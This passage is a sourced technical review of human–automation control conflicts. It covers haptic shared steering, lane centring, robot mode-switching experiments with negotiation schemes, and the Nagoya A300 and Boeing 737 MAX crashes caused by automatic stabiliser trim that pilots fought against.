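De Winter replies that the benefits in ordinary driving are small. On a narrow simulated road, drivers were on average 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering manually and 7.4 centimetres with haptic guidance. The gain was larger on a wider road, from 23 centimetres to 14 or 16 depending on the type of guidance. But automation keeps to the centre better than people do anyway, so if that were the aim, no human would be needed in the loop. In one experiment, drivers with a haptic accelerator pedal kept a slightly less steady distance to the car in front.

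Drivers may also use the gain to drive faster. *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017) reports that people in the same narrow-road experiment drove at an average of 113.3 km/h with guidance and 105.7 km/h without. The effect disappeared when the guidance weakened above a threshold speed. Designers can therefore prevent the speeding, but the fastest drivers then get less help.

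De Winter's other argument concerns the counter-forces. If the software starts to change lanes and the driver wants to stay, or the reverse, the two will push against each other. Software that predicts the driver's intentions can make this rarer, but no prediction is perfect. In a survey of commercially available systems, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because lane-keeping assistance was uncomfortable. Drivers who find it annoying enough will switch it off and get no benefit. De Winter adds that haptic guidance may itself cause mode confusion, because the forces can be too weak to feel when the car is on course or the driver's grip is light.

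De Winter's strongest numbers come from a simulator experiment on emergency steering by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues. The automation steered to avoid a pedestrian, but in some runs the experimenters made it steer into oncoming traffic instead. De Winter uses the results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation acted correctly in 99% of them and steered into traffic in the other 1%.

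| Arrangement | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Traded control, with the steering wheel disconnected | 10 |
| Haptic shared control, strong guidance | 55 |
| Haptic shared control, weak guidance | 228 |

The figure of 10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the automation steers the wrong way. Traded control avoided every collision when the automation was right and none when it was wrong. With shared control, drivers could sometimes prevent the automation's mistakes, but much more often they interfered with a correct swerve. De Winter calculated that traded control would still result in fewer collisions than shared control if the automation were wrong in a quarter of emergencies.

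Abbink objects that emergency systems don't belong in the comparison, because automatic braking activates less than a second or so before a crash and drivers don't rely on it in normal driving. De Winter replies that this protects the argument by ruling out the counterexample. Abbink's position is stronger on this point. An emergency manoeuvre is over before a driver has time to grow inattentive, so it is little evidence about who should steer during the hour before. But the table does show that a human hand on the wheel can do harm as well as good, and Abbink's account of the benefits leaves out the harm.

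The third author, Sebastiaan Petermeijer, looks for common ground and finds gaps in both positions. Abbink claims that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally involved, but there is little evidence for this, and someone who uses haptic guidance for a long time might hold the wheel without paying attention. Some evidence suggests that sharing control doesn't guarantee that drivers keep doing their part. Volvo's Pilot Assist applies guiding torque and requires drivers to hold the wheel. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reports that after a month with the system, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

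Petermeijer also describes a test-track comparison of traded and shared control, in which the same algorithm guided a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With shared control, they corrected the path and felt the wheel push back. Both are annoying, but the drivers preferred shared control.

De Winter and colleagues hypothesise that the choice between trading and sharing control depends on the complexity of the surroundings. In their account, trading works on a motorway in good conditions, because the automation rarely needs help and can alert the driver well in advance. Sharing suits much urban driving, where the automation's limits are harder to predict, because a driver who is already steering can correct an error at once. The most complex traffic, such as in a crowded city centre, still requires manual driving.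 These boundaries will move as automation improves. The results of George and colleagues fit the hypothesis, since sharing helped most clearly when the automation failed without warning.

### Lane centring that switches off when the driver steers

Some cars on the market already share steering with the driver, while others trade it. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 American owners of cars with lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. In the Ford and Nissan systems they covered, lane centring stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, which the researchers call cooperative steering. The Tesla and General Motors systems switched off when the driver did this. Tesla drivers then had to turn lane centring back on, while the GM system could resume by itself, but only after the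 driver had brought the car back to the lane centre.

Switching off is an effective way to prevent a fight, because the driver never has to push against the motor for long, but it may also discourage drivers from stepping in. Owners watched videos of a car passing a pickup truck with a trailer. In one version, the truck swerved in and out of its lane. Owners of cooperative systems were 29% more likely than owners of systems that switch off to say that they would steer to one side when passing the swerving truck (95% confidence interval 12% to 46%). They were also 48% less likely to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel (22% to 67%). On an empty road, the two groups did not clearly differ in whether they would use their hands. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests that drivers may be less willing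 to steer when the system switches off because "it's a pain to reactivate the system again and again".

Few people in any group said they would leave their hands off the wheel in front of a swerving truck (9% of Tesla owners, 11% of GM owners, 7% of Ford owners and 3% of Nissan owners), so the 48% sounds larger than it is. The figures also come from a survey rather than observed behaviour. The analysis accounted for how often people normally drove hands-free, but buyers of different brands may differ in other ways.

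Cooperative steering can also lead to fights. Mueller and colleagues mention systems that stay on but resist so strongly that drivers complain of having to fight them. Some manufacturers have responded by making the resistance start high and then drop quickly as the driver keeps turning, so priority shifts more smoothly from machine to driver.

More worryingly, most people in all four groups thought that their lane centring stayed on while they steered, including the Tesla and GM owners, whose systems switch off. Owners with this false belief are confused about the mode every time the system switches off, even though one argument for switching off is that it avoids mode confusion. Such a driver could move aside to give a lorry more room, then relax their grip because they think the car is still steering. A rule meant to keep two agents from steering at once would then leave nobody steering.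 The survey covered beliefs and intentions, so it can't show how often this happens on the road.

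## Switching control back and forth between operator and robot

When a mode switch gives control to either the operator or the software, they fight over it by switching back and forth rather than by giving opposing inputs at the same time. This happened often enough in Birmingham that the causes are fairly clear, and several stem from how the robot's software decides when to switch.

### How the software decides

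Chiou and colleagues' software includes an idealised planner that never drives the robot. The planner uses the robot's position, its destination and the map, but has no information about unmapped obstacles or sensor noise. The software calculates the error by subtracting the robot's actual forward speed from the planner's ideal speed.

A brief hesitation shouldn't trigger a switch, so the software uses a running average:

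new average = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous average

The error can't exceed 0.1 metres per second, its value when the robot stands still but should be moving. Chiou and colleagues set the threshold for a switch at 0.07. If a robot has been driving perfectly and then stops completely, the average error passes that threshold after 20 readings, but it never reaches the threshold if the error settles at 0.05.

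The weight of 0.06 and the threshold came from human behaviour. Chiou and colleagues replayed runs from an earlier experiment, in which only the operator could switch, and looked for the values that best reproduced the timing of the operators' own switches. Even so, the first version switched far too often in a small pilot. Its replacement grades the error as small, medium or large, with overlaps between the grades, and applies three rules:

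1. If the error is small or medium, keep the current mode.
2. If the error is large and the robot isn't reversing, change the mode.
3. If the error is large and the robot is reversing, keep the current mode, because whoever is driving is probably backing out of a tight spot.

These rules are the same whoever is driving, so a large error takes control away from a slow operator just as it does from slow navigation software. Switching makes sense only if the operator accepts it and the agent receiving control can do better than the one losing it, but the switching software checks neither condition.

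When an operator is inspecting a hazard sign, the navigation software can reduce the error by driving to the middle of the room, but that doesn't help anyone read the sign, so the operator takes control back. The unmapped box in the doorway caused the same problem. Because the box wasn't on the planner's map, an operator edging past it seemed too slow by the planner's estimate.

The reversing rule shows that a little context can prevent a fight over control. But no rule based only on speed and error could handle the case of the sign, because a robot standing in front of a sign produces the same readings as one whose operator has turned away to do something else. The software should take over only in the second case.

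### The two Birmingham experiments

In the simulated experiment, both assumptions were easy to satisfy. Sixteen people drove a robot through an arena and back. Noise disturbed the robot's laser sensor in one area, and in another the operators had to compare drawings of rotated objects. The two disturbances never overlapped, so either the operator or the robot was always fit to drive. The table compares these runs with those of the 12 volunteers in the real offices.

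| Experiment | Who could switch | Completion time | Switches per run | Switches by the software | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Operator only | 418.5 s | 10.4 | 0 | 43.6 |
| Simulation | Operator and software | 374.2 s | 13.6 | 1.3 | 33.2 |
| Simulation | Software only | 392.3 s | 3.1 | 3.1 | 28.9 |
| Real robot | Operator only | 327.9 s | 9.08 | 0 | 25.9 |
| Real robot | Operator and software | 349.5 s | 15.08 | 3.42 | 29.9 |
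| Real robot | Nobody (joypad only) | 366.3 s | 0 | 0 | 38.9 |

Practice may make the software look better than it is in the simulation, since the operator-only runs had taken place seven months earlier. When both the operator and the software could switch modes, the software never did so for four of the 16 people. The software-only runs are more informative. They needed only about three switches, and people rated them the least demanding, so many of the operators' own switches were probably unnecessary. Operators could not reverse a switch in these runs, so there could be no struggle over the mode.

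In the offices, Chiou and colleagues varied the order of the three arrangements, so practice can't explain the differences between them. Letting the software switch control as well as the operator raised the total by six switches per run, a statistically reliable increase. The software made an average of 3.42 switches per run and the operators made 11.66, about 2.6 more than when only they could switch, as one would expect if they were reversing most of the software's decisions.

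The fights over control did little measurable harm. The 12 runs produced one collision in total whether or not the software could switch, and workload didn't differ reliably. Operator-only switching was reliably faster than driving by joypad alone, but switching by both sides was not. Participants said they generally trusted the software but that it was sometimes intrusive and kept them from driving freely.

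Pausing for a couple of seconds after each switch couldn't settle these fights, because the pause gave the software no new information. If the operator still wanted to read the sign when the pause ended, the robot was still off the planned route. A longer pause would slow the switching, but a neglected robot would also wait longer for the software's help.

### Do the switches slow people down?

In the real-robot experiment, the more often the software switched control, the longer the operator took to finish (a correlation of 0.68). Chiou and colleagues suggest that fights over control may have slowed operators down, or that the software may have switched control more often for operators who were already struggling.

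The second explanation is hard to rule out because the software switches when progress is slow. Slow drivers would trigger more switches even if the switches did no harm, and longer runs leave more time for switches. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.18 to 0.90 based on 12 people. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by blocking a random selection of the software's switches and checking whether those runs finished sooner.

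### When the operator doesn't know there is a conflict

The Birmingham operators knew when the software had switched modes, because an alarm sounded and a synthetic voice announced the new mode. In an experiment in Toulouse, Mercier and colleagues created a conflict over control that most operators failed to recognize. Fourteen people searched for targets with a ground robot. While the operator was steering by hand to identify a target, a hidden experimenter simulated a failing battery, and the robot began driving back to base. The battery icon turned from green to orange, the mode label blinked and changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Return to base" appeared in green.

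Ten of the 14 operators kept trying to identify the target and never understood what was wrong. For nine of them, the conflict lasted 50 seconds. The robot also kept following its plan without taking the conflict into account.

An eye tracker recorded what each person looked at. The four who understood did so in 6 to 35 seconds, and all of them had looked at the battery icon and at least one of the other two signs, the new mode label and "Return to base". None of the other ten had done so. Two of those ten had looked at both the label and "Return to base", but not the battery icon, and still did not understand. People seemed to need to see a reason for the robot's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

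In a second experiment with 12 people, Mercier and colleagues had the software respond when the operator missed the signs. It replaced the video image the operator was concentrating on with the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base" for four seconds. Ten people handed control back at once. The other two understood the message but thought the battery would last long enough for the robot to stay near the targets, so they kept control for 26 and 50 seconds.

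This is a strong result for such a simple message, though it comes from comparing two separate groups. Hiding the video is acceptable when a ground robot is already driving itself home, but it would be dangerous if the person still had to steer. The message works by getting the human to give way, which is good only if the software is right about the battery.

A message of this kind would not have ended most of the Birmingham fights. Those operators already knew the robot was in autonomy mode, and they took back control because they still had something to do.

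### Giving the software more information

If the software switches control at the wrong moment because it has too little information about the operator, one remedy is to have it monitor the operator. Petousakis and colleagues used a webcam to estimate which way the operator's head was turned. Their rules apply in order of priority, and attention comes near the top. If the operator isn't facing the screen, the robot runs in autonomy mode; otherwise, rules much like the older ones apply.

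This change stopped the software from handing control of the robot to an operator who was busy with another task. The average number of switches fell from 6.4 to 5.5 and the workload score from 34.9 to 30.4. Completion time hardly changed, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Measuring attention alone can't solve the problem of the sign, because an operator reading it on the video feed is facing the screen. The software also needs information about where the operator wants to go. Chiou and colleagues point out that a new destination may mean the operator has started exploring, in which case the planner's ideal speed is no longer the right standard.

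Panagopoulos and colleagues' software uses both kinds of information and applies a hierarchy of seven rules. The estimated destination helps it tell a deliberate detour from poor driving. The averages they report work out to 129 conflicts and 16 collisions in 13 runs with the older rules, compared with 62 conflicts and 3 collisions in 13 runs with the new ones.

The p-value printed for the drop in collisions from 16 to 3 is 0.23, which would mean the drop could easily be due to chance. That value is probably a misprint, since the average number of collisions under the new rules is also 0.23. The drop is still encouraging, but a few bad runs could have contributed many of the 16 collisions.

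Even so, about half of the conflicts remained. A webcam can detect that an operator has turned away, but an operator can also face the screen while thinking about something else. Any estimate of the destination depends on the operator's movements, so it may be wrong just after the operator changes plans, when a mistaken switch is most annoying.

### Switching before trouble starts

The older software reacts only after the robot has slowed down. Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, tested software that chooses the mode in advance. It divides the route into stretches by hazard, such as sensor noise or uneven ground. For each type of stretch, a table lists how well the robot performed in earlier simulations when a person drove and when it drove itself. The software selects the mode with the better record,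 and the operator can override it.

Fourteen people drove a simulated robot with both versions of the software. The experimenters counted a conflict whenever an operator reversed one of the software's switches within two seconds. Conflicts averaged 6.43 per run with the older software and 2.21 with the new one. The operators were also supposed to say "conflict" aloud when they disagreed, and the average number of these reports fell from 3.86 to 1.71. Nine operators preferred the new software, four had no preference and one preferred the old.

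Part of this advantage came from Ramesh and colleagues hard-coding the match between each stretch and its entry in the table. In an unfamiliar building, the software would have to recognize the hazards itself. With the new software, people also drove by hand for 45% of the run, up from 36%, and took longer to answer the puzzles they were given as a second task (10.4 seconds instead of 7.9). The reduction in conflict may therefore have come partly from giving the operator more of the work.

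Runs took 178 seconds with the new software and 171 with the old, a difference that was not statistically reliable. If fights over control were the main reason people finished late, removing two-thirds of them should have saved some time. The result is therefore some evidence that slow driving leads to more switches, although the extra manual driving could have cancelled out any time saved.

The one participant who preferred the older software said that it "makes silly mistakes which are easier to identify and correct". The new software's mistakes might be harder to detect. This objection is serious because operators who rarely disagree with the software may also stop checking it.

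Practice could reduce fights over control without any change to the software. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), 20 people each completed five runs. Half the participants used the older switching software, and half used operator-only switching. Trust and the sense of mutual understanding increased over time among those who used the software. Participants reported both in a questionnaire, so these results don't show whether conflicts became less frequent. Greater trust makes an operator more willing to accept a switch, but it doesn't make the agent receiving control better at the task.

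### Asking before switching

The remedies so far let each side change the mode without the other's agreement. Another approach requires them to try to agree first. *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* (Rothfuß, 2022) describes a procedure that Owan and colleagues proposed in 2017. The two sides have a limited time to agree on who should have control. If they don't, a fallback rule for the particular task decides according to priorities set in advance. Designers must therefore still settle whose choice prevails when the two sides can't agree.

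Rothfuß, working with the Birmingham laboratory, added a negotiation to the older switching software. When either side wants a different mode, a display shows both choices and a bar counting down from four seconds. Either side can give way at any time. The software decides how long to hold out by comparing the values of the two modes. The current mode is worth 1 minus the error (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and the other mode is always worth 0.8. The larger the difference *d* between the two values, the longer the software insists on the better one. It gives way after

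*t* = 4 × *d*^ε seconds

where ε is a positive number that sets how stubborn it is. The next table uses ε = 1 as an illustration.

| Error | Value of current mode | Value of other mode | What the software proposes | When it gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Keep the current mode | 0.8 s |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either | At once |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Switch | 1.6 s |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Switch | 3.2 s |

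Because *d* can never exceed 0.8, the software always gives way before the four seconds are up, for any positive ε, so an operator who keeps insisting always wins. This is more like a delayed veto for the operator than a negotiation between equals, and the delay gives the operator a chance to reconsider.

Ten experienced robot operators tried both versions in a simulated search for victims. In two areas, Rothfuß provoked disagreement by having them inspect red balls that lay off the planned route.

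| Average per run | Older software | With negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 238.4 s | 231.4 s |
| Collisions | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Conflicts or negotiations | 8.7 conflicts | 7.1 negotiations |
| Workload score | 51.7 | 38.8 |

With negotiation, the operator and robot disagreed almost as often as with the older software, but fewer collisions happened during their disagreements. Twelve of the 18 collisions with the older software happened during conflicts, compared with one of the eight with negotiation. The remaining collisions were nearly equal in number, six with the older software and seven with negotiation. Rothfuß observed that operators who were fighting over the mode couldn't concentrate on avoiding obstacles. The sample was small, and Rothfuß reports no significance tests for these figures. Six people finished faster with negotiation, three were slower and one took the same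 time.

The experiment also confirms that the fights in the offices were not peculiar to one building. The older software produced frequent conflicts in this experiment and in those of Panagopoulos and colleagues and Ramesh and colleagues. But all three experiments used simulators and involved Birmingham researchers, so independent groups using other switching software might find quite different rates of conflict.

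Negotiation takes time. In four seconds, the robot in the Birmingham offices travels 1.6 metres at its top speed of 0.4 metres per second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres. At least four of the ten operators wanted to be able to take control instantly and negotiate only when the software asked for it. Mirsky and colleagues list delay and the effort of coordination among the drawbacks that rules for transferring control have to take into account. Chiou and colleagues had suggested that the operator should be able to insist in the middle of a manoeuvre, and the software in a critical situation, but this again requires judging which situations are critical.

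Negotiation also requires the operator to respond, and one of Rothfuß's participants warned that an operator with tunnel vision might miss a negotiation altogether. If the software treats silence as refusal, a busy operator can block a takeover without knowing it, and the robot may stand still with nobody driving. If it treats silence as consent, an operator who is concentrating can lose control in the middle of a manoeuvre and start a new fight by taking it back. Whether the operator is facing the screen may be a poor basis for choosing between these rules, because the operators in Toulouse who missed the robot's return to base were looking at their screens.

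## Pilots fighting flight automation: Nagoya and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots and flight automation can work against each other through two different parts of the tail. The pilots may then feel only that the controls have become heavy, without knowing why, whereas a driver steering against a lane-keeping motor can feel its resistance through the steering wheel. This happened to pilots in three crashes, one of an Airbus A300 in 1994 and two of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

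Pilots raise or lower an airliner's nose mainly with the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tail that move when pilots push or pull the control column. The elevators are attached to the horizontal stabiliser, a larger surface that also pivots, but more slowly. To trim the aircraft, pilots or automation adjust the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its pitch without a constant push or pull on the column. If the stabiliser moves too far the wrong way, the elevators can't compensate.

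### Nagoya, 1994

On the evening of 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an A300-600R from Taipei, was approaching Nagoya with the first officer flying by hand. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, just below the thrust lever's knob. This selects go-around mode, in which the automation adds thrust and guides the aircraft into a climb so that the crew can abandon a landing.

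The captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage it, as the crew still meant to land. Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The investigators couldn't establish which, but they suggest the crew hoped to return to the normal descent path in land mode. Because go-around mode was still on, the autopilots began a go-around instead.

| Local time | Event | Stabiliser | Elevators |
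|---|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | First officer triggers the lever at about 1,070 feet | 5.3° nose-up | 0° to 1° nose-down |
| 20:14:18 | Autopilots engage at about 1,040 feet | 5.3° nose-up | 3.5° nose-down |
| About 20:14:36 | Stabiliser stops close to its limit, at about 880 feet | 12.3° nose-up | 8.5° nose-down |
| 20:14:57 | Stall protection adds thrust at about 570 feet | 12.3° nose-up | 9.9° nose-down |
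| 20:15:03 | Captain takes over and pushes fully forward | 12.3° nose-up | Near the nose-down limit |

The A300's designers let pilots overpower the autopilot's elevator commands in case the autopilot malfunctioned. In go-around mode, however, pushing the column didn't stop the autopilot from trimming. While the first officer pushed the nose down, the autopilot kept moving the stabiliser to raise it. At first these inputs cancelled out and the aircraft flew level, so its path didn't reveal the conflict. The vehicle in Varga and colleagues' simulated deadlock similarly stood still between two opposing pushes.

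The first officer pressed the electric trim switch three times, probably to relieve the force on the column, but the switch doesn't work while an autopilot is engaged. According to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the crew could have taken back the stabiliser by turning the trim wheel by hand, which would have disconnected the automatic trim.

The crew's beliefs are less certain. The captain pointed out twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode, and told the first officer to push. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considers three explanations: the captain didn't realise that the autopilots were on, thought the first officer had already left go-around mode, or believed from experience with the Boeing 747 that a pilot could overpower the autopilot. The first officer may have tried to leave the mode by pressing the land button,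 which has no effect in go-around mode. To leave go-around mode completely, a pilot has to select both a different vertical mode and a different lateral mode.

The first officer disconnected the autopilots at 20:14:49 and two seconds later said, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The autopilot no longer opposed the pilots, but the stabiliser stayed where it had left it. As the aircraft slowed, the stall protection raised the thrust, which pushed the nose up further because an A300's engines hang below its wings. The captain took over, gave up the landing and added full thrust. The aircraft climbed steeply, reached a pitch of almost 53 degrees, stalled and crashed at 20:15:45. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

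Nothing in the cockpit had drawn the crew's attention to the moving stabiliser. Its position indicators and trim wheels were on the pedestal between the seats, out of sight of pilots watching the runway, and the cockpit was dark. Airbus had originally designed an audible warning that sounded when the stabiliser moved, in both manual and automatic flight. When British regulators asked Airbus to reduce the excessive sounding during automatic landings, it removed the warning altogether for flight under autopilot command.

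### Three earlier incidents and a deferred repair

Three crews had already survived a similar conflict. In 1985, the crew of an A300 pushed the nose down while the autopilot was holding a selected altitude, and the autopilot trimmed the stabiliser fully nose-up. Airbus responded by adding a function that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed or pulled the column with more than 15 kilograms of force. But the function did not work in go-around mode or in the last part of an automatic landing.

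The next two incidents occurred in go-around mode. Near Helsinki in 1989, an A300 pitched up more than 35 degrees and slowed to 94 knots before the captain recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand. In Moscow in 1991, an A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees and went through repeated stalls and steep climbs. According to the FAA, its crew thought the autopilot was still engaged when it had already disconnected. They were fighting an autopilot that was no longer flying the aircraft but had left the stabiliser out of position.

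In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that extended the autopilot disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet, but classified it as "recommended" rather than mandatory. China Airlines decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair. None needed repair before the crash ten months later. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the abnormal trim. That seems right, mainly because the autopilots would have disconnected early. By the time the first officer disconnected them by hand, the stabiliser had been near its limit for about 13 seconds.

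### Lion Air 610

Boeing's 737 MAX has a Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trims the nose down when the aircraft flies at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing). It works only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. Boeing added it to improve how the control column feels at high angles of attack.

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS originally used only one of them on each flight. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, when Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, MCAS was using an inaccurate replacement sensor on the left side that read about 21 degrees higher than the one on the right.

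As soon as the aircraft lifted off, a stall warning began to shake the captain's column. The captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, automatic trimming moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about ten seconds. One unit is one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down. The captain trimmed back, and the crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS from activating. They probably didn't know the flaps had this effect, because they retracted them again less than three minutes later. The cockpit voice recorder captured no discussion of it.

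From then until the crash, MCAS activated at least 26 times in about six and a half minutes, and the pilots trimmed nose-up at least 34 times. While the captain was flying, the activations came about every 15 seconds and lasted one to seven seconds. The captain mostly countered them, usually returning the stabiliser to more than 5 units. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read it aloud.

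The captain then asked the first officer to take control. KNKT's account of the handover includes no warning from the captain about the repeated trimming. The first officer trimmed back too little, and the force needed to hold the nose up grew.

| Start of activation (UTC) | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim afterwards | Stabiliser after the activation | Pull on the column |
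|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 units | – |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s, in two inputs | 2.9 units | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 units | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 units | 93 lb (42 kg) |

In these four rounds, the stabiliser received 23 seconds of nose-down trim and 10 seconds of nose-up trim. At the end, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. All 189 people on board died.

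The pilots and MCAS repeatedly counteracted each other because pressing the trim switch stopped MCAS but also reset it. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds later, MCAS started again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim fully back to neutral each time. The size of each new command depended on the angle of attack and the speed, regardless of how far earlier commands had moved the stabiliser.

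Pulling back on the column didn't stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s this interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled that interruption while MCAS was active. The Lion Air crew also had no message that the sensors disagreed, because a software error had tied the alert to an optional display. Only about 20% of airlines had bought that display, and Lion Air hadn't.

The trim wheels turned whenever the stabiliser moved, so the crew had some feedback. But another function also moves the stabiliser during an ordinary manual climb, which makes a turning wheel a poor sign of trouble. The captain's constant trimming shows an awareness that the nose kept dropping, but not necessarily an understanding of why.

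### Ethiopian 302 and the cut-out switches

Two switches beside the thrust levers cut power to the stabiliser's electric motor. Moving either one to the cut-out position stops MCAS but also the pilots' electric trim, so they must then turn the trim wheel by hand.

The cut-out switches had worked on the same Lion Air aircraft the night before the crash. With the same faulty sensor, the previous crew fought repeated nose-down trim until they used the switches. When they later restored power, the automatic trim returned, so they cut it off again and trimmed by hand until they landed in Jakarta. In the maintenance log, they reported speed and altitude readings that disagreed and a warning light, but not the trimming.

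After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent 737 MAX operators instructions that included using the switches. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board, according to a summary by BEA, the French accident investigation agency. MCAS again responded to a false reading from one sensor, and the plane crashed about six minutes after takeoff.

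The crew used the switches early. According to the Aviation Safety Network, a database of air accidents, the third MCAS command didn't move the stabiliser, which is consistent with the power being off. But the switches only prevent further movement, and the first two activations had already left the aircraft badly out of trim. Holding the nose up took 80 to 110 pounds of force (36 to 50 kilograms). The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did.

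The captain asked the first officer to trim by hand, but the wheel was too heavy to turn. The Independent attributes this to the aircraft's very high speed, which increases the air's force on the stabiliser. The pilots therefore turned the power back on. A fourth MCAS command then pushed the nose down again, and everyone on board died in the crash.

The cut-out switches therefore left the pilots with two bad options. They could keep the power on and use electric trim while fighting MCAS, or cut the power, after which neither they nor the automation could move the stabiliser, though it urgently needed moving.

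### How resistance made matters worse

At Nagoya, the autopilot was working as designed, but in a mode the crew didn't want. On the 737 MAX, a false measurement activated MCAS when it wasn't needed. The Nagoya crew could have ended the conflict by accepting the climb, at least before the stabiliser had moved far, whereas the 737 MAX crews couldn't safely yield to MCAS because it would have put the aircraft into a dive.

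Yet in both designs, when pilots resisted the automation, it did more of what they were resisting. At Nagoya, the first officer's push kept the autopilot from achieving its climb, so it trimmed further. On the Lion Air flight, the pilots' trimming reset MCAS so that it could activate again. In effect, the automation gained authority during the conflict without any rule or decision granting it.

A driver who can overpower the motor on a shared steering wheel once can do so again if the motor's torque has a fixed limit. A stabiliser, however, keeps its position after a command ends, so the effects of successive commands can add up. A pilot who can easily counter one command may be unable to counter several combined.

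### How far the crews and their training contributed

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission blamed both the crew and the design for the Nagoya accident. It criticised the crew's poor coordination and the captain's late takeover, as well as the missing warning, the unclear manual and the decision not to make the modification mandatory. The manual described the override as protection against a faulty autopilot and warned pilots not to use it against one that was working normally, but gave no criterion for telling the two situations apart.

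Training hadn't filled the gap. The checklist for the first officer's simulator course listed a demonstration of autopilot misuse during a go-around as completed, but the investigators couldn't clarify what it had involved. The captain's older checklist didn't include the demonstration. French and Taiwanese representatives said the simulator in Thailand where the captain trained couldn't reproduce the override in go-around mode.

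Indonesian investigators (KNKT) attributed the Lion Air crash in large part to Boeing's assumptions about pilots. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes their finding that these assumptions, "coupled with the repetitive MCAS activations", proved incorrect. Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, and had not examined repeated false activations. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, told the Los Angeles Times (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019) that the report confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA's oversight had been inadequate. But KNKT also listed weaknesses in both pilots' training records, including the first officer's difficulties with manual flying.

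Investigators publicly disagreed about the Ethiopian crash. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, Ethiopia's final report attributes it to repeated MCAS commands caused by a false sensor reading. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, replied that an impact, most likely with a bird, had torn off the sensor's vane. It also called Ethiopia's criticism of missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had already informed the airlines.

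The NTSB also argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Flightradar24 reports that the NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its crews, and that BEA also drew attention to the crew's actions. *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (AviationPros, 2023) describes such disagreement among authorities in the same investigation as rare.

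The NTSB is probably right that recovery was possible. The Lion Air captain repeatedly restored the trim with the electric switches, and the previous Lion Air crew landed safely after cutting power to the electric trim. A crew that did both, in that order, should have been able to control the aircraft. But the pilots had to get the order right while a false stall warning was shaking the column, and Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators had required written instructions, not formal training. A small mistake in timing or order could leave the controls too heavy to move, so a written procedure was weak protection.

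### What the redesigns fixed

After Nagoya, the French authorities required operators to make the A300 modification within 24 months. The FAA gave American operators 60 days. Boeing changed MCAS so that both sensors must agree before it activates, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and the pilots can always overcome its maximum effect with the column.

| Change | What it fixes | What remains |
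|---|---|---|
| Force on the column disconnects the autopilot | A long push no longer produces more and more opposing trim | Trim already applied stays, and in go-around mode the A300 function worked only above 400 feet |
| Comparison of two sensors | One false reading can't activate MCAS | Two sensors with similar errors can still agree |
| One activation per event | The effects of repeated commands can't add up | One unwanted command is still possible |
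| A limit that the column can overcome | Pilots keep enough control even if the command is wrong | They may have to hold the column until they restore the trim |

The last minute of the Lion Air flight shows roughly why the limits on repeating commands and on their size matter. Two of the eight-second activations each moved the stabiliser by about 2 units. Starting from 5.4 units, one such command would leave it at 3.4, and a second without correction would take it to about 1.4. The aircraft began its rapid descent with the stabiliser at about 1.5 units.

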